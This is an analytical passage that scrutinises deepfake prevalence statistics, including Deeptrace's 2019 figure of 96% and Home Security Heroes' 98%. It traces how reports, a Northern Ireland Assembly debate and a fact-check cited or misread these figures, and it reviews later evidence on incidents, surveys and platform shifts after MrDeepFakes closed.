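These numbers do not form a consistent series of "deepfake videos online". One count for June 2020 is three times another, and in 2023 the count for a group of 35 sites was more than twice the count for the whole web. Each number is the size of one collection, which depends on the sampling frame, how the counter treated copies and how many older videos had already disappeared. None of the counters published an estimate of how much they had missed.

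The two counts of pornography sites are good evidence of the volume of deepfake pornography, and Han and colleagues' crawl is the best documented count in the table. But neither count can be used to calculate pornography's share of all deepfake videos, because nearly everything on those sites is pornography. Researchers would also need to count other kinds of deepfake video, with a search equally likely to find them.

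The pornographic share of deepfake videos rises only if pornography grows faster than other deepfakes, so fast growth on pornography sites doesn't by itself show that the share rose. At the pace of the first nine months of 2023, the 35 sites covered by WIRED would have received about 151,000 uploads that year, roughly double the number for 2022. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* found that entertainment deepfakes were also growing by more than 100% a year. If both rates held across the web, the pornographic share would have stayed about the same. This is weak evidence, because the rates come from different collections and partly from different years. The increase from Deeptrace's 96% to Home Security Heroes' 98% is even weaker evidence that the share rose, because the two publishers searched different lists of places four years apart, and a change of list could easily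 produce a two-point difference.

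## How the figures have been cited and disputed up to 2026

### Citations in policy and research

In 2026 politicians and researchers were still citing both Deeptrace's 96% figure and Home Security Heroes' later 98% figure, often without giving the year and sometimes misstating what the publishers had counted.

*Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief that the Washington think tank CSIS published a week before the US election of November 2024, put non-consensual intimate media at "96 percent of all synthetic videos online as of 2019". Because the brief included the year, readers could see that the number was old. But CSIS uses "synthetic" for anything that AI has generated or altered, including digital avatars in corporate training videos, and Deeptrace had not looked for those.

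The 2024 survey *Behind the Deepfake* states the 96% figure in the present tense and gives the year only in the reference. However, its authors go on to complain that much of the existing work predates the latest improvements in the technology.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an annual review of research on AI risks by academics from around the world, also states the 96% figure in the present tense. Its summary attributes the figure to "studies" and its main text to "one study", but the only source it cites is Deeptrace's 2019 report. A few lines later, it shows AI-generated pictures made between March 2022 and November 2025 to illustrate how fast image generators have improved. Deeptrace finished counting before any of those generators existed. The 2026 report also acknowledges that comprehensive and reliable statistics are lacking, which may be why it uses such an old figure.

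Other writers have misreported what the figure measures or when it was published. On 8 October 2019, the day after Deeptrace published its report, Dazed wrote that 96% of all deepfake videos "feature women", but 96% was the share that were pornographic. Öhman calls Deeptrace's work a 2021 report, although his own reference gives 2019.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study, reported an unrelated 96%, the share of downloadable image models that targeted women. The researchers judged gender from the subject's name, and the figure covers models for any kind of picture, sexual or not. Anyone who remembers Deeptrace's finding as Dazed reported it could easily mistake the Oxford result for confirmation.

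### A misreading of the YouTube data

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quoted the 96% correctly but misread Deeptrace's breakdown of who appeared in the videos. It stated that most deepfake abuse targeted "female entertainers" (99% on pornography sites and 81% on YouTube), followed by "female politicians" (12% on YouTube).

The 99% figure is right for women, because every subject Deeptrace identified on the pornography sites was a woman. Ajder and colleagues found that 81% of the subjects on the YouTube channels worked in entertainment and 12% in politics, but those percentages cannot be right for women alone, because they include both sexes and 61% of the subjects were men.

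Deeptrace did not publish a breakdown by both sex and profession, but its totals limit the possible figures. Women were 39% of the subjects, and people outside entertainment were 19%. Female entertainers were therefore at least 20% of the subjects, if everyone outside entertainment was a woman, and at most 39%, if every woman was an entertainer. Politicians were 12% of the subjects, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been women.

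| Share of subjects on the YouTube channels | 2025 Safety Report | Possible range in Deeptrace's data |
|---|---|---|
| Female entertainers | 81% | 20% to 39% |
| Female politicians | 12% | 0% to 12% |
| All women | At least 93% | 39% |

The word "abuse" is also wrong, because the channels published non-pornographic deepfakes, many of them film parodies or satire. The authors probably carried "female" over from the pornography sites, since Deeptrace's charts show the two groups side by side.

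The mistake hides one of the clearest contrasts in the evidence, that deepfakes on mainstream platforms mostly show men. In Öhman's 2023 sample, men were 89% of the people shown on YouTube and 72% of those on TikTok. Only six of the TikTok videos showed female politicians, and none of the YouTube videos did. The 2026 Safety Report's passage on sexual deepfakes leaves out the YouTube percentages.

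### A debate in Northern Ireland

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly cited both headline figures on 26 January 2026, during a debate on online safety and violence against women and girls. Connie Egan of the Alliance Party cited the Home Security Heroes report for the 98% and for a 550% rise in deepfakes since 2019. She also said that 99% of the victims of deepfake pornography were women and girls. Diane Forsythe of the Democratic Unionist Party used the same report but applied the 550% to pornographic videos alone. This made little difference, since pornographic videos rose by about 568% based on the two publishers' figures.

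Gerry Carroll of People Before Profit said that 96% of deepfakes were non-consensual pornography and that 99% of this material featured women. Deeptrace reported 96% and 100%, and Home Security Heroes reported 98% and 99%, so his pair of figures matches neither report. Carroll also left out the word "videos", which extends the claim to images and audio.

FactCheckNI asked all three members for their sources. Egan cited the 2023 report. Carroll's office had taken its figures from a press release by the End Violence Against Women Coalition, a British campaign group, which cited Sensity. On 4 February FactCheckNI concluded that each statistic was "supported by evidence". It cautioned that the technology was changing quickly and that both reports came from cybersecurity companies rather than academic research. It also suggested that the 98% figure should "perhaps take primacy" because it was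 more recent.

This verdict shows that the members had a published source for what they said, but not that the source was right. FactCheckNI's evidence for the three statistics is the list of key findings in Home Security Heroes' own report, which confirms only that the company made the claims. Testing the 98% figure would require a list of the sites searched, the rules for sorting the videos, or an independent count. WIRED had already reported one such count in 2023, and it is hard to reconcile with Home Security Heroes' total.

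It is also doubtful that the newer figure, 98%, should be preferred. It was itself more than two years old by January 2026, and it is harder for outsiders to check than the 96%.

In its opening summary, FactCheckNI says a major international study "highlighted" the same results. This wording suggests independent support, although FactCheckNI explains later in the article that the study, the 2025 Safety Report, was citing Deeptrace. FactCheckNI also quotes the report's sentence about female entertainers on YouTube without correcting it. The 96% figure has appeared in a press release, an Assembly debate, a fact-check and two editions of an international report, but all of them rely on a single count from the summer of 2019.

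### Criticism and defence

Many who cite the figures don't discuss how the publishers obtained them, but Öhman's peer-reviewed article criticizes Deeptrace's study design and extends that criticism to Home Security Heroes. He still accepts that the numbers suggest deepfakes are perhaps mainly pornographic, and he uses Home Security Heroes' data several times in his own argument. He mainly objects that the focus on pornography and disinformation has led researchers to neglect the comic and artistic deepfakes that most people see.

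The 96% figure can be well defended even if it is not exact, because it drew attention to a harm that fears about elections had hidden. That was the point of Cox's 2019 article for VICE, and it would be almost as strong if the true share were 90%. Later events have also supported it. According to Raza, there was no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election in 2024.

The 96% figure seems to have influenced politicians more than engineers. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 dealt with videos of public figures, and only one dealt mainly with non-consensual intimate imagery (real or synthetic sexual images made or shared without the person's consent) produced by the victim's peers. Raza partly blames access to data, because researchers can share face-swaps of politicians and actors but not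 collections of abusive images.

### Whether pornography still dominates

Deeptrace measured pornography's share of videos. Later evidence uses other units, and the answer changes with the unit.

Pornography makes up a much smaller share in counts of reported incidents. In its 2026 report, the detection company IdentifAI classed 24.6% of cases as political and 20.1% as fraud. If those categories do not overlap, pornography accounts for at most 55.3%. Resemble AI, which also sells deepfake detection, counted 821 attacks in the first half of 2026, about one in six of them sexual.

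Both tallies come from vendors and include only reported cases. They can therefore miss a faked nude of a schoolgirl that nobody outside her school hears about, whereas a faked video of a head of state makes international news. Incident counts also give a case with one file the same weight as a case with a million. The incidents in Resemble AI's tally for the same six months involved 3.46 million files. Of the files it could attribute, the company linked 87% to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Sexual deepfakes could therefore be a small minority of incidents but a large majority of files.

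Fraud causes larger financial losses than any other use of deepfakes. Raza cites FBI reports of losses in the billions from fraud that uses synthetic media. In one 2024 case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake.

Surveys count people rather than videos. The 2026 Safety Report cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% (roughly 350 people) said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. The true rate may be higher, because victims cannot report images they have never discovered. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), also based on a multi-country survey, found that almost a quarter of respondents had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse. Threats to share images were the most common form, and digitally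 altered images were the least common.

*Behind the Deepfake* describes an older survey that produced a much higher figure. In 2019 Flynn and colleagues questioned 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and 14.1% said that somebody had made, shared or threatened to share a fake or altered sexual image of them. The question covered ordinary photo editing as well as deepfakes, which probably explains much of the gap. Men reported higher rates than women, whereas Deeptrace found that all the subjects were women. But Deeptrace had looked at celebrities on public sites, where an altered photograph circulating among acquaintances would not have appeared.

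In the survey reported in *Behind the Deepfake*, 18.8% of British adults said they had seen deepfake pornography. The 2026 Safety Report mistakenly gives this figure as 15%, which is the average for three questions, about deepfake pornography (18.8%), deepfake scams (9%) and other harmful deepfakes (15.8%).

Even that figure is well below those for harmless or political material. About half of the 1,403 respondents had seen deepfakes of entertainers, a similar share had seen deepfakes made for fun or education, and 34.1% had seen deepfakes of politicians. These figures count people who have seen each kind at least once, so someone who watches deepfake pornography every day counts the same as someone who saw it once. Memory is also unreliable. When the researchers asked about political deepfakes they had invented for the survey, an average of 3.5% of people claimed to have seen them.

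The available viewing figures are too poor to settle whether people watch pornographic or mainstream deepfakes more. Öhman suggests that mainstream deepfakes may attract more views. He compares the views in his sample with Home Security Heroes' total for the ten largest dedicated deepfake pornography sites, but that total is only about a fifth of what Han and colleagues found on MrDeepFakes alone. Öhman's own totals also conflict. He gives 361 million views for YouTube in one place, but his later breakdown of YouTube views by the race of the person shown adds up to only about 40 million. His sample must have missed many mainstream videos, so his suggestion could still be right.

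Raza ranks harms by the number of victims and puts intimate imagery made by peers first. The main example Raza gives is the wave of deepfakes in South Korean schools in 2024, in which more than 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Raza also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse. The charity assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

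The ranking is plausible, but Raza does not calculate a total for each category, and nothing in the paper shows that classmates made the videos the foundation assessed. Raza acknowledges that every source has some reporting bias and claims only to establish the direction and rough size of the harms. Other surveys suggest the problem is common among teenagers, whom surveys of adults miss. *Deepfakes on Demand* cites findings that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

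If Raza is right, sexual deepfakes are still the largest problem, but the victims differ from the entertainers in Deeptrace's data. The 96% figure contains almost no information about schoolchildren, colleagues or former partners.

### What a count of videos would now miss

A company that repeated Deeptrace's search today would find a smaller part of the problem. "Nudify" apps, the successors of DeepNude, and the models in the Oxford study mostly produce still images rather than videos. Some of those models took about 15 minutes to train, with as few as 20 pictures. Each model can generate any number of images on its owner's computer, and a search of websites would find only those that somebody posted. Much of what people share goes through private messaging.

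MrDeepFakes, a site dedicated to deepfake pornography, closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It is not certain that the vote caused the closure.

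In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened next on three other sites: the message board 4chan and two large sites they did not name. For each site, they combined sections for other kinds of pornography into a baseline that had followed the same trend as the deepfake section before the vote, then measured how far the deepfake section departed from that baseline afterwards.

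Activity did not fall overall. The deepfake section of the first unnamed site averaged 737 more posts a week than the baseline predicted, and 111 more new contributors. On the second, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, while those tagged "fakes" or "celebrities" showed no significant change. The board for sexual requests on 4chan gained about 3,294 posts a week, although that result is statistically weaker because there were few other sections for comparison.

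The cause of the increase is less clear, because activity on the first site began to climb in mid-March, before the House vote and around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two laws from that of the closure. Their results are good evidence that sexual deepfakes survived the loss of the best-known site, but weaker evidence that its users moved to these three sites.

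All three host deepfakes in a section of a much larger site rather than on a dedicated one. One site shows that section only to people with an account, and 4chan deletes its threads after a short time. Deeptrace's search for "deepfake porn website" might have missed all of them. Yet the deepfake section of the first site alone has had 12,151 contributors, compared with 1,880 on MrDeepFakes.

The people in the images have changed too. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes. The posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, and few of them would have the Wikidata entries that Deeptrace relied on.
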